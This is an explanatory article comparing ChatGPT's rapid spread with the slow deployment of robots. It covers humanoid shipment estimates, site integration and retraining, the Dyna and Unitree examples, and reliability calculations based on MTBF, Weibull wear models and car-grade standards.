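# Why robots reach users more slowly than AI software: distribution, hardware reliability and the missing "ChatGPT moment"

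## What would a "ChatGPT moment" for robots be, and how far off are today's numbers?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, using software to work out its motions. Factories have used robots for decades, mostly for welding, painting and other work that repeats exactly. In the 2020s many companies began building robots for more varied work, and people who follow the field often ask when robots will have their "ChatGPT moment", a reference to the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022.

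### What happened with ChatGPT

ChatGPT answers requests in ordinary language. UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated that it reached 100 million monthly active users within two months of launch, faster than any previous consumer app, according to the Financial Times article *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment*. A monthly active user is anyone who opens the app at least once in a month, so the estimate includes people who tried it only once.

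Most of the growth came later. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and on July 31 OpenAI announced that it had passed one billion active users, according to CTV News. By September 29 the company was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). ChatGPT reached a billion users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data (*ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*).

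Hardly any of these people had to buy a machine first, because they could open ChatGPT in a web page or app on a phone or computer they already owned. They could also use a free version, which OpenAI now funds partly through advertising, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

### How the phrase came to robots

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did much to popularize the phrase "ChatGPT moment" for robots. The Financial Times quotes him as saying in January 2025 that this moment was "just around the corner" for general robotics, and in January 2026 that it was "nearly here" for physical AI. "Physical AI" is a wider term than "general robotics" because it covers any AI that controls a machine in the real world, including self-driving cars. Progress in self-driving could therefore make the later prediction come true without any general-purpose robot.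 Nvidia sells chips and software to robot makers, which gives Huang a commercial reason for optimism.

People mean different things by a "ChatGPT moment" for robots. Some mean a technical breakthrough, such as a single AI model that lets a robot do many jobs without special training for them. Others mean a burst of public attention. A third group means that robots go from a niche technology to everyday use by a large part of the public within months.

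With ChatGPT, these came so close together that one name could cover them all. The technology was somewhat older, though, since OpenAI had been selling developers access to similar models before ChatGPT let anyone use one in November 2022.

For robots, the three have not arrived together. Public attention came early. In January 2025, humanoids from Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, danced on the Spring Festival Gala, China's main Lunar New Year television show. A year later, Unitree and two other Chinese makers, AgiBot and UBTECH, were among the highlights of CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. Few of the people who watched either event got a robot as a result.

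Technical success does not always lead to mass use either. Kroger, an American supermarket chain, announced in November 2025 that it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses, which pick and dispatch grocery orders with technology from the British company Ocado. At the same time it expanded its work with Instacart and DoorDash, whose self-employed workers do the shopping. According to a Financial Times column, such warehouses cost a lot up front and need a steady volume of orders to pay for themselves, and Ocado's seem to do better in the densely populated UK. The column does not blame the technology, and it concludes that jobs robots can do will not necessarily go to robots.

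Mass use is therefore the demanding sense of "ChatGPT moment", and also the easiest to check, because one can count the machines and the people who use them.

### Kinds of robot, and what a robot consists of

The oldest common type is the fixed arm, a jointed arm that stands in one place and repeats motions an engineer has programmed. Mobile robots move on wheels or legs. They include carts that carry goods across warehouses and four-legged machines such as Spot, from the American company Boston Dynamics. A humanoid has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs. A self-driving car is also a robot by the definition above, though few people call it one.

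PwC's *2026年智能机器人产发展白皮书* (2026), a white paper on the Chinese industry, groups robots similarly into industrial robots, wheeled and four-legged robots, and humanoids. PwC expects these types to coexist for a long time, each doing its own kinds of work. The argument for humanoids is that workplaces already suit human bodies, so a humanoid could in theory work in them without any rebuilding.

The definition of a humanoid is loose. Galbot, a Chinese company, sells the S1, a machine with two arms on a wheeled base, for heavy loads in factories and warehouses. Many people would hesitate to call that a humanoid, yet market researchers list Galbot among the leading humanoid makers.

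Whatever its shape, a robot of the newer sort has five main parts:

- The body is the frame, the joints and the hands or grippers.
- Actuators move the joints. Each one combines a motor with gears and electronics, and a humanoid has a few dozen of them.
- Sensors include cameras, gauges that measure the angle of each joint, and instruments for balance and force.
- The battery supplies the power, unless the robot stands in one place and runs from the mains. Spot works for about 90 minutes before it has to recharge.
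- The controlling model is the software that turns sensor readings into commands for the actuators.

The controlling model has changed most. Traditional factory arms run a fixed program, while newer robots often use a robot foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. One common design is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Developers have begun to combine it with a world model, which predicts how the robot's surroundings will change in the next few moments. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) believes this combination makes robots more dependable in changing surroundings and lets them take on new tasks after few or no examples.

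The model is the only part of a robot that resembles ChatGPT. A company can copy it to a thousand robots for very little money, but someone has to build each robot's body, with its actuators, sensors and battery.

### How many humanoids there are

Most talk of a ChatGPT moment for robots is about humanoids. Makers shipped more than 16,000 of them worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint figures that ПРАЙМ reported in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). Third-quarter shipments were nearly 50% higher than the average of about 11,000 for the first two quarters. In August, Counterpoint forecast more than 50,000 shipments for the year, which makers can now reach by shipping about 12,000 in the fourth quarter, fewer than in the third.

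The consultancy Omdia counted more than 13,000 humanoids for 2025, according to Fortune (2026). AgiBot and Unitree shipped over 5,000 each, while the American companies Figure AI and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred. Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a higher total.

Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ more widely. IDC, another market research firm, estimated nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026), while the Californian firm Smart Analytics Global estimated 19,100 (GDN Online, 2026). The highest estimate comes from a Chinese industry body, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists it alongside two of the others.

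| Who counted | First half of 2026 | First half of 2025, given or implied | AgiBot, first half of 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 5,100 | 8,400 | GDN Online |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | about 5,500 | 9,700 | Counterpoint Research |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | about 4,700 | over 8,600 | Gasgoo |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000, Chinese makers only | – | – | ChinaTechNews |

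The DIGITIMES headline *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives the same figure as Counterpoint, and the two are probably the same count.

The two largest makers account for about four-fifths of the gap between the firms' totals. Counterpoint counts 1,300 more AgiBot robots than Smart Analytics Global does, and at least 1,100 more from Unitree. AgiBot quotes the Counterpoint number. It also told the press that it had produced 20,000 humanoids in all by September, as the Global Times reported in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That fits Counterpoint's count fairly well, though a company may keep some of the robots it builds.

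IDC's total is higher for a different reason. IDC counts fewer AgiBot robots than Counterpoint does, but about 4,000 more from all other makers. It may define humanoids more broadly or have better information on small makers.

The 2025 totals may also differ because Counterpoint counted installations and Omdia counted shipments. A robot that a maker keeps for its own trials or data collection could be included in one total and not the other.

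Smart Analytics Global puts Chinese makers' share of shipments at more than 97%, while IDC puts China's share at about 78%. The first figure is most likely the share of robots built by Chinese companies, and the second is the share shipped to China.

These differences don't change the comparison with ChatGPT. By Counterpoint's and Omdia's figures, makers have shipped between 51,000 and 54,000 humanoids since the start of 2025. ChatGPT has more than 20,000 weekly users for each of them. The comparison is a little unfair because one robot in a shop or theme park serves many people, but even if every robot served a hundred people a week, they would reach about five million, a twentieth of the users ChatGPT had after two months.

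Shipments in the first half were roughly four times the previous year's level. If they kept quadrupling every year from 50,000 in 2026, they would pass 100 million a year in 2032. Smart Analytics Global and IDC (2026) both predict much slower growth, to about half a million shipments a year by 2030.

### What the robots are for

A shipment count is also a poor measure of how much work robots do. More than 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research, according to Counterpoint. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as greeting visitors or fetching items in an unstaffed pharmacy. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%. About 4,000 of the 22,000 robots shipped worldwide therefore went to factories and warehouses, and Counterpoint describes many pilot projects in those sectors.

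"Data production" means recording robots as they do tasks, to train robot foundation models. Such recordings are much scarcer than text on the internet, so companies set up centers where workers steer robots through tasks, often by remote control (teleoperation). Leju Robotics, another Chinese maker, has placed its Kuavo humanoids in several of these centers. These robots are closer to laboratory equipment than to finished products, because buyers want them for improving later robots.

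In April 2026 IDC put performances, education, data collection and guided tours at more than 85% of deployments. That is close to Counterpoint's result, which comes to about 80% once service and guidance are added to the other two groups. TechNode (2026), however, reported alongside the 19,100 count that industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about half the year before. If Counterpoint is roughly right, factories and warehouses cannot account for most of that share, so most of it must be commercial. China has an active rental market in humanoids for shows and events, and a robot that dances at a shop opening can be classed as either entertainment or commercial.

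Industrial uses account for a slightly larger share of humanoid revenue than of units. Counterpoint Research attributed 26% of 2025 humanoid revenue to entertainment, 22% to data production, 17% to manufacturing, 15% to services and 6% to warehousing. Factory models tend to be larger and more expensive than entertainment models.

Unitree's sales show how modest the typical humanoid is. The company shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, mostly its small G1, and Counterpoint says it is strongest in research and education. The Global Times reports revenue of 1.817 billion yuan for the first nine months, including 665 million in the third quarter, which leaves about 1.15 billion for the first half. Unitree also sells four-legged robots, but even if all of that revenue came from humanoids, they would average under 165,000 yuan each, or about $25,000. Unitree made a net profit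 of 387 million yuan over the nine months, so there is real demand for these robots, much of it from people who study or exhibit them.

The mix is starting to shift. In the third quarter, according to ПРАЙМ, Counterpoint named service uses as the new source of growth and pointed to shops, theme parks and public transport. UBTECH's share of shipments rose from 4.4% in the first half to 19.8% in the third quarter, which means it shipped about three times as many humanoids in three months as in the previous six. In August Counterpoint described UBTECH's customers as mainly carmakers and electronics manufacturers. If those customers bought most of the new robots, factory use grew more in the third quarter than Counterpoint's emphasis on service uses suggests.

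## How does a chatbot reach its users, and how does a robot reach its own?

Someone who wants to try ChatGPT can be using it a minute later. A carmaker that orders a humanoid robot has to wait for the manufacturer to build and ship it, and then for engineers to set it up.

### How ChatGPT reaches a user

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. OpenAI copies the file to servers in data centers. Each server can answer many people because each person sends questions only occasionally.

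Most users reach OpenAI's servers through the ChatGPT web page or app. Others use another company's product, which passes their requests to OpenAI through a programming interface (API), a set of rules that lets one program call on another. Either way, the model runs in the data center and the user's device only has to send the question and display the answer, so an old, cheap phone is enough.

New versions reach users the same way, and nobody needed a new device for GPT-6. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI began extending it beyond its paying users to people on the free version and on Go, a low-cost subscription (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*).

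Even paid use can grow very quickly under these conditions. OpenAI told reporters in early December 2026 that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February it had reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million business users. If the December figure covers both groups, ChatGPT gained roughly 40 million paying users in about nine months, without OpenAI having to ship them anything.

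### What limits a chatbot

Serving one more chatbot user has a small cost, because every answer takes electricity and time on expensive chips. OpenAI has a limited number of chips, so it rations them. In August 2026 it gave free users unlimited text chats (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*, 2026), but paid plans still have usage limits. In November OpenAI admitted a billing mistake in its launch of GPT-6.2. After the correction, the same work uses more of a subscriber's allowance, so paying users can reach their limits up to 40% faster (Barlow, *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, 2026).

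OpenAI made that change for all its paying customers at once, by altering how it counts their use. It can also use the same chip to serve Europe in the afternoon and California a few hours later. A robot in a German warehouse can't work in Ohio when its shift ends.

In the long run, chatbots also depend on physical construction, because more users and larger models need more data centers. But the company builds these in a few places, without involving its customers.

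### How a robot reaches a user

A robot maker has to buy or make the actuators, sensors and batteries, assemble and test every unit, and then ship it to the customer, sometimes across an ocean. AgiBot told the Global Times that building a prototype in a laboratory is a separate challenge from setting up supply chains, delivery networks and long-term maintenance.

Someone also has to survey the site, checking the floor, lighting, power supply, wireless signal and the routes people walk. The customer and the supplier then decide which objects the robot will handle, how fast it will work, and what should happen when it drops one.

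Next comes integration, the work of fitting the robot to that one site, including the layout, tools, software links, safety checks and staff training. The software links alone can be a large job. A warehouse robot has to receive its assignments from the system that tracks the stock, coordinate with other robots on the same floor, log what it does and report faults, as described in *The physical AI deployment gap*, from the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Even a robot that could pick up any item perfectly would be useless there if it couldn't receive the order list. For ordinary factory arms, regional firms known as systems integrators do most of the integration.

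The supplier must also show that the robot is safe around people, which can take months when the robot runs on learned software.

Robots with a foundation model often need extra training on site as well. The light, the backgrounds and the camera angles differ from those in the laboratory, and a16z gives the example of a robot whose success rate might drop from 95% to 60% when it moves. Workers then record new examples, often by teleoperation, and engineers retrain the model and test it again. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi took about four months to raise the success rate on one factory task, inserting a self-tapping nut, from 90.2% to 98%, according to It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*

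Once the robot works, the customer's staff have to learn to use it, and many industrial employers have to repeat the training often because their workers don't stay long. Lucid Bots, an American maker of cleaning robots, includes this among the lessons from its first 500 machines in *Built in America, Built for ROI* (2025).

Robots also need repairs. When Lucid Bots relied on equipment from the Chinese drone maker DJI, repairs took about four and a half months on average, and some machines never came back. The company now does repairs in the United States and says they take days. It advertises its American production, so it has a reason to stress the contrast, but faster repairs also matter to a cleaning firm that could otherwise lose its robot for a season.

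When a robot that runs on learned software fails, a technician can't find the fault by reading the program, because the robot's behavior comes from millions or billions of learned numbers. It may be hard to tell whether the camera, the model or a worn joint caused the failure.

### How long it takes

Nobody seems to have surveyed these stages systematically, and most available figures come from companies that sell robots or study them for investors. These companies report delays of months, and sometimes years.

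Conventional automation usually starts with a custom-built workstation and code written for one maker's robots, and integration takes a long time, according to *Selling Robots Like Software* by Sacra, which researches private companies for investors. Sacra's *Last mile robotics reliability bottleneck* reports that small teams building their own robots often spend five to six months connecting arms, cameras and controls before they can collect any training data.

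The longest delay comes from customers. As chief executive of Boston Dynamics, Robert Playter said in a discussion at the CES show in January 2026 that companies often need two to three years to get used to robots before they are ready to buy more. According to McKinsey, the consultancy that moderated the discussion, he added that forecasts of exponential growth rarely allow for this.

Boston Dynamics expects a slow rollout even at Hyundai, the carmaker that controls it and needs little persuading to try its robots. Playter described tests that were just beginning, more advanced pilots in 2027 and factory deployments around 2028.

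Some companies are trying to shorten the process. Dyna Robotics, an American start-up, sells a pair of robotic arms on a compact wheeled base, according to Sacra's *Dyna Robotics*. It designed the unit to fit existing workstations, so customers don't have to rebuild them. Dyna's staff roll the unit into place, map the space with cameras, run a short calibration and hand it over to the workers, who operate it from a simple screen. No engineer has to write special code for the workstation.

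Deploying a robot still takes a good deal of work. In its job advertisement *Deployment Engineer*, Dyna Robotics asks for someone who can fit a plug to a network cable, deal with overheating processors and talk a customer's IT department through changes to its firewall.

### How long would 100 million robots take?

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after launch. Makers shipped just over 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 64,000 a year. At that rate, shipping 100 million would take about 1,560 years, and even at a million a year it would take 100 years.

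Production is growing, so this is not a forecast. One shared robot can also serve many people. If each served 100, a million robots would be enough for 100 million users, and makers could ship them in under 16 years at the current rate, or in one year at a million a year. If each robot instead served a household of three, 100 million users would need about 33 million robots, which would take about 33 years to make at a million a year.

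Wear, by contrast, increases the number of robots makers must build. If a robot lasts five years, makers have to replace a fifth of all robots every year, and the number in use can never exceed five years' production. At 64,000 a year, the number in use would level off at 320,000, short of even the million shared robots. A million a year would support five million. Keeping 100 million in use would take 20 million new robots a year. The five-year life is only an assumption, but even if robots lasted ten years, makers would still have to build ten million a year.

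### Is a shipped robot a way to reach customers?

Some investors and founders hope to get around slow installation by supplying robots first and selling software for them later, much as phone makers sold phones and developers then wrote apps for them. York Yang, a co-founder of Dyna Robotics, criticized this idea in a May 2026 essay on X, *What 10 months in production taught us about the robotics "bubble"*. Yang began by noting that robotics companies raised more than $18 billion between 2022 and 2025, and that annual funding tripled over that period.

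According to This Week in Robotic Learning's *There are no robotics companies*, Yang thinks robots will take longer to produce real commercial value than current funding levels imply, but doesn't say the technology will fail.

RoboHorizon's *The Robotics Bubble Isn't Demos, It's the Deployment Nightmare* (2026) covers the argument about placing robots first. A distribution channel lets a company reach customers repeatedly, and Yang holds that it has to keep producing value for them. If a robot performs well in a demonstration but doesn't earn back its cost once installed, the customer stops using it, and nobody wants to buy software for an idle robot. For Yang, the real channel is the whole system around the robot: assessing sites, defining tasks, capturing data, finding faults remotely and sending out updates.

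Yang also suggests judging a company by whether each deployment goes faster than the one before. A company that fails this test has, in Yang's words, "built inventory and PR".

Speed is worth measuring because it determines how many trained people a company needs. A crew that takes four weeks per site can finish 13 sites a year, so a company would need about 7,700 crews to open 100,000 sites a year. At one week per site, it would need about 1,900. A company can also grow by hiring more crews at the same speed, as installers of elevators or solar panels do, so a failed test doesn't rule out a decent business. But it makes a sudden rollout very unlikely, because the company would first have to find and train all those people. Such people are already scarce, according to a16z's *Robotics Needs Fewer Roboticists*, which attributes the rarity of real deployments partly to a lack of operators who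 care about customers and reliability.

Yang cites Unitree, which earned 73.6% of its revenue from research and education, according to its prospectus for a stock market listing. Industry accounted for 9%, mostly for receiving visitors and guiding tours, and real manufacturing work brought in only about $2 million. Similarly, Elon Musk admitted in January 2026 that practically none of Tesla's Optimus humanoids were doing useful work in its factories.

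The Unitree figures suggest a narrower conclusion than Yang's, though. Laboratories buy these robots to experiment on, and can use them for that on arrival. Unitree therefore has a channel to researchers but lacks a comparable one to factories, and selling more robots to universities won't necessarily create it.

Lucid Bots may pass Yang's test, which is about how long each delivery takes. The company took five years to deploy its first 100 robots and four months to go from 400 to 500, which is 15 times as fast. But that figure measures how often it delivers a robot, so the increase could come from shorter installations or just from more customers and staff. Lucid Bots also chose to master one job before adding others, which makes its sites much more alike.

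Yang has a stake in the argument, since Dyna builds its own hardware, trains its own model and installs the result, which is the combination Yang recommends. Dyna has also made deployment sound easier than the essay does. In September, Robotics & Automation News (2025) quoted the company as saying that its robot "simply works out of the box" in new environments. Both accounts can be true if the company meant only the model, which may need no new data at a new site, and the essay is describing the rest of the deployment. Dyna's robots folded more than 200,000 towels in three months at a laundry in Sacramento, and one of them served over 700 cans at a Red Bull event in eight hours, with a success rate above 99%. These are good results, but they don't show whether Dyna's tenth site went faster than its first.

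This Week in Robotic Learning, a newsletter, agrees with Yang about the bubble but defends companies that do research first and deploy later. It describes Dyna and its rivals as research labs that will eventually run out of money, and argues that they should publish more of what they learn, including their failures. If nobody yet knows which approach will work, as the newsletter claims, early skill at installing robots may be less valuable than Yang thinks, because a much better model might change what an installation involves.

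Integration slows a robot's arrival but also makes the robot hard to replace, according to *From Punchline to Platform*, by the American law firm Foley & Lardner. Customers can cancel a software subscription fairly easily, while a robot that is part of daily operations tends to stay. Robot companies may accept slow installations because they expect to keep the customers.

### Why a car carries AI better than a humanoid does

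Yang also thinks the common comparison between humanoids and self-driving cars fails, because a car is useful before it can drive itself. People buy it to get to work, and they pay for the body, the motor and the repairs whether or not it has any AI. The maker can build in cameras and a computer, sell the car at a normal price and add driving software later. Lucid Bots points out that Tesla got the data behind its Full Self-Driving software from cars that customers had already bought and were driving.

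A humanoid without capable software has no such first use. Yang describes it as "a 60-pound machine with 28 degrees of freedom and no purpose". (A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move.) Car buyers also had garages, roads and insurance long before anyone offered them driving software. Humanoid makers have to create the product, the demand and the repair network at once.

Teleoperation lets a humanoid do useful work and produce training data before it can work autonomously. But somebody has to pay the remote operator, whereas an ordinary car is usually driven by its owner, who is unpaid.

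The advantage of cars is limited because driving software can only reach cars with suitable cameras and computers, and robotaxi companies still expand city by city. Some robots are also more like cars than humanoids are. Lucid Bots' machines, for example, work with a human operator, so a cleaning firm can earn money with them while the maker improves their automation.

### What can new software speed up?

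An obvious reply to Yang is that a robot can improve after it has been installed, because its maker can send it a better model over the internet. Dyna already does something like this with its first model, DYNA-1, which improves through nightly updates, according to Sacra's *Dyna Licensing Robot Intelligence APIs*.

The reply is strongest for ordinary robot arms, because factories already own so many of them. Sacra's *Foundation Models Commoditize Robot Arms* describes how the Danish company Universal Robots offers an AI add-on for its arms, while the American company Covariant has sold AI upgrades for warehouse arms built by other companies. Like cars, these arms had paid for themselves, or at least been in use, before AI was added.

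The reply is weaker for humanoids because so few exist. A perfect update released today would reach at most about 54,000 of them, plus a small number shipped before 2025, and many of these robots perform at shows or stand in laboratories. New software would shorten some stages of getting each additional robot to its user, but not others.

| Stage | What new software can do | What still takes time |
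|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and shipping | Almost nothing | Parts, assembly, testing, transport |
| Site survey and task definition | Let the robot cope with more kinds of site | Agreeing on the task, checking power and space |
| Links to the customer's systems | Reuse connections from earlier sites | Unusual or old systems, network access |
| Safety check | Little, and a changed model may need a new check | Tests on site, paperwork |
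| Data collection on site | Possibly remove most of it | Rare situations, checking the results |
| Staff training | Replace programming with spoken or written instructions | Getting people used to the robot |
| Support and repair | Find faults remotely, warn of some early | Spare parts, technicians, travel |

The largest savings may come from data collection. Dyna trained its next model, DYNA-2, on up to a million hours of video that people had recorded from their own point of view, according to Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. After some further training on robots, the model's overall score on 14 tasks rose from 20% with a thousand hours of video to 53% with a million. It failed completely at turning a key in a lockbox until it had a million hours of video, and then succeeded 90% of the time. With more video, robots may soon need much less practice at each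 new site, but a score of 53% is far too low for a robot that works without supervision.

A robot's onboard computer also limits which models it can use. ChatGPT can switch to a much larger model without any change to the user's phone, because the model runs in a data center. A robot often has to run its model on board, since sending every camera image to a data center and waiting for the reply takes too long. a16z estimates that a model with seven billion parameters might issue 10 to 20 commands per second on a robot's own computer, while handling objects often requires 20 to 100. Developers address this by using smaller models, or by pairing a slow model that plans with a fast one that controls the movements. Even so, the best new model may not run on a robot that a customer bought two years earlier.

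Testing robots also takes time. According to KrASIA's *Robotics will not get its "GPT moment" by following LLMs*, which reports the views of AgiBot's chief scientist, a better score on recorded data shows only that a model fits those recordings. Developers need real robots to find out whether it can handle a new place, deal with rare disturbances and recover from its own mistakes. They can run thousands of chatbot tests at once on rented servers, but a robot takes as long to fold a towel in a test as it does at work, and each test run at the same time needs another robot.

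## What does car-grade reliability mean, and is it enough for a robot?

A robot maker can send a better AI model to an installed robot overnight, but it can't repair a worn gearbox remotely. How fast robots can spread therefore depends partly on how long their bodies last, and people in the industry often take the car as the standard. *Automotive lessons for humanoids*, by the French market research firm Yole Group, presents the car industry's defect levels and million-unit supply chains as a model for humanoid makers.

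Car-grade reliability means the durability and defect levels that carmakers require of their parts and vehicles. Whether a robot built from car-grade parts will last as long as a car depends largely on how many hours a day it works.

### Failure rate, MTBF and availability

The usual measure of reliability is the mean time between failures, or MTBF. According to IBM's *What is mean time between failure (MTBF)?*, this is the total hours a group of machines has worked divided by the number of breakdowns. If ten robots work 1,000 hours each and have five breakdowns between them, their MTBF is 2,000 hours. The failure rate is the inverse of the MTBF, here one failure per 2,000 working hours.

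As long as the failure rate stays constant, the chance that a machine works for t hours without a breakdown is

R(t) = e^(−t/MTBF)

where e is about 2.718. A robot with an MTBF of 2,000 hours has a 90% chance of getting through its first 200 hours, and a 37% chance of reaching 2,000. Most machines therefore break down before they reach their MTBF, because a few that run for a very long time pull up the average.

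The formula is more useful for a large group of machines than for a single one. Siemens' *Mean Time between Failure (MTBF)* (2019) gives the example of 20,000 components with an MTBF of 60 years. Each has a 1.65% chance of failing within a year, so the owner should expect about 330 failures. Siemens adds that electronic components fail much less often than this in practice.

Availability is the share of planned working time in which a machine is able to work:

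Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + repair time)

For a customer, repair time runs from the breakdown until the robot is working again. It includes waiting for a technician and spare parts, and that wait can be far longer than the repair itself.

### Why the simple formula fails for worn parts

Failure rates usually change over a machine's life. Many machines break down early because of a faulty part or a mistake in assembly. The rest then have a long period of rare, more or less random failures. Finally the parts wear out and the failure rate rises. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve, after the shape of the graph.

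Manufacturers can catch many early failures by running new machines before shipping them. ANSI's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1992) sets minimum tests for this purpose.

Wear is a bigger problem for the formula. MTBF describes only the flat middle of the bathtub curve, and Siemens warns that people often mistake it for service life, which is how long a part works before wear sets in. The two can be very different. In a rich country, roughly one 30-year-old in a thousand dies in a given year, so 30-year-olds have an "MTBF" of about 1,000 years, although nobody lives that long.

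With a constant failure rate, a ten-year-old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This is roughly true of many electronic parts during their useful life, but not of gears, bearings and cables. That is a problem for robots, which have many of these parts.

### What forty joints do to a robot

If a robot needs all its parts to work, their failure rates add up. *Robot Mean Time Between Failures (MTBF) Calculator*, from the actuator maker Firgelli, compares such a robot to a chain that breaks at its weakest link. The comparison leaves out that a longer chain breaks sooner, even if all its links are equally strong.

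A hypothetical humanoid has 40 actuators, each with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 50,000 hours, or nearly seven years at 20 hours a day. The MTBF of the whole robot is 50,000 divided by 40, or 1,250 hours, so on the same schedule it breaks down about every two months.

If each repair takes 24 hours, availability is 1,250 / 1,274, or about 98%. That may be good enough for one robot, but an operator with 1,000 of them would face 16 breakdowns a day and need a standing crew of technicians. A million robots would need 16,000 repairs a day.

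A robot that takes a week to repair misses 140 planned working hours, which lowers its availability to 90%. If repairs took four and a half months, as Lucid Bots' once did, availability would fall to about 32%.

For the same robot to break down only once every 10,000 hours, or about once every 16 months, each of its actuators would need an MTBF of 400,000 hours.

The illustration is too harsh in treating every actuator as essential, since a humanoid with a stuck finger may still be able to work. If only 25 of the 40 actuators were essential, the MTBF would rise to 2,000 hours. But the illustration also leaves out the sensors, wiring, battery and computer. If these together failed as often as all 40 actuators, the MTBF would be 625 hours, half the original figure.

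Wear makes a long chain of joints even less reliable. Engineers often describe it with the Weibull formula, R(t) = e^(−(t/η)^β), where η is the age by which 63% of parts have failed and β sets how closely the failures cluster around that age. The formula reduces to the simple one when β is 1, and the failure rate rises with age when β is above 1.

Suppose each of a robot's 40 joints has a gearbox with an η of 20,000 hours and a β of 3. A single gearbox has a 98% chance of lasting 5,000 hours, but the chance that all 40 last that long is only about 54%, and the chance that they all last 10,000 hours is under 1%. The owner should expect the first gearbox to wear out after about 30% of a typical gearbox's life.

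### How carmakers get reliability

Car-grade reliability starts with the parts. Many carmakers require chips to pass AEC-Q100, a set of stress tests from the Automotive Electronics Council, an industry body. In one test, the chipmaker runs 231 chips from three production lots for 1,000 hours at high temperature (125°C for a common grade), and none may fail. Other tests cycle the chips between heat and cold or expose them to humidity. A related standard, AEC-Q101, covers individual transistors and diodes. Chipmakers that sell car-grade parts now want robot makers as customers too, as Nexperia's *Humanoid robots* illustrates.

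A well-designed part can still fail if the factory makes it badly, so carmakers expect suppliers to hold a certificate under IATF 16949, a quality management standard for the car industry. A supplier has to work out in advance how its part could fail, control the important production steps, and be able to trace a faulty part to its batch. Outside auditors check the factory regularly.

Carmakers count defects per million parts because a car has roughly 30,000 parts, including every screw. If one part in a million were defective, about 3% of new cars would contain a bad part. With 100 bad parts in a million, the average car would contain three.

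Before launch, carmakers fit years of wear into months by driving prototypes over rough test tracks, shaking parts on rigs and putting whole cars in climate chambers. After launch, they learn from warranty claims what fails and at what mileage, and because they pay for those repairs, they have a reason to fix the cause. If a defect is dangerous, they have to recall the cars and repair them for free.

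This feedback needs volume, and humanoid makers don't have it yet. A carmaker can sell as many units of one popular model in a few months as all humanoid makers combined have shipped since the start of 2025.

### How reliable are cars today?

The American research company JD Power surveys car owners and counts problems per 100 vehicles. Owners of new cars in the United States reported 175 problems per 100 vehicles in the first 90 days, down from 192 a year earlier (*Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality*, 2026). Owners of three-year-old cars reported 204, the highest count since JD Power redesigned the study in 2022 (*Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit*, 2026).

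The figure of two problems per car may make cars seem less reliable than they are, because few of those problems leave a driver at the roadside. More than a quarter of the problems with three-year-old cars involved the infotainment system, and the most common complaint was trouble connecting a phone. Better cupholders contributed more than anything else to this year's improvement in new cars.

Chinese owners reported 192 problems per 100 cars over six months, and about 54% of these were malfunctions rather than features the owners disliked, according to JD Power (2026). That is about one malfunction per car. If the average car runs for an hour a day, it malfunctions about every 175 hours. A robot that malfunctioned at the same hourly rate and worked 20 hours a day would do so about every nine days. The comparison is rough, because many faults in cars come with age and have little to do with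 hours of driving, but it shows how much cars' reputation for reliability depends on their being parked most of the time.

The three-year study is also relevant to the hope that software will improve robots after delivery. Two-fifths of the American owners had received a software update in the past year. Only 27% of these said it had improved the car, while 58% noticed no difference.

Cars also last a long time. The average age of cars and light trucks on American roads reached a record 13 years in early 2026, up from 10.4 years in 2008, according to *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026) in 헤럴드경제 미주판, the American edition of a Korean business newspaper. IBISWorld's *Average age of vehicle fleet in the US* also estimates 13.0 years for 2026.

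Cars stay on the road longer partly because they are more durable, but 헤럴드경제 미주판 also points to high prices and interest rates, which lead people to repair old cars instead of buying new ones. More than 110 million American vehicles are between 6 and 14 years old, the age at which demand for parts and repairs is strongest. A 13-year-old car is therefore evidence of both good engineering and a good network of garages.

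Owners scrapped about 4.5% of the 289 million light vehicles in the United States in a year, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). If they scrapped cars of every age at that rate, the average car would last about 22 years.

### How many hours does a car work?

A car that covers 150,000 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour runs for 5,000 hours, or about an hour a day over 13 years. A robot that works 20 hours a day passes 5,000 hours in 250 days, so a part that would comfortably outlast a car may not last a year in the robot.

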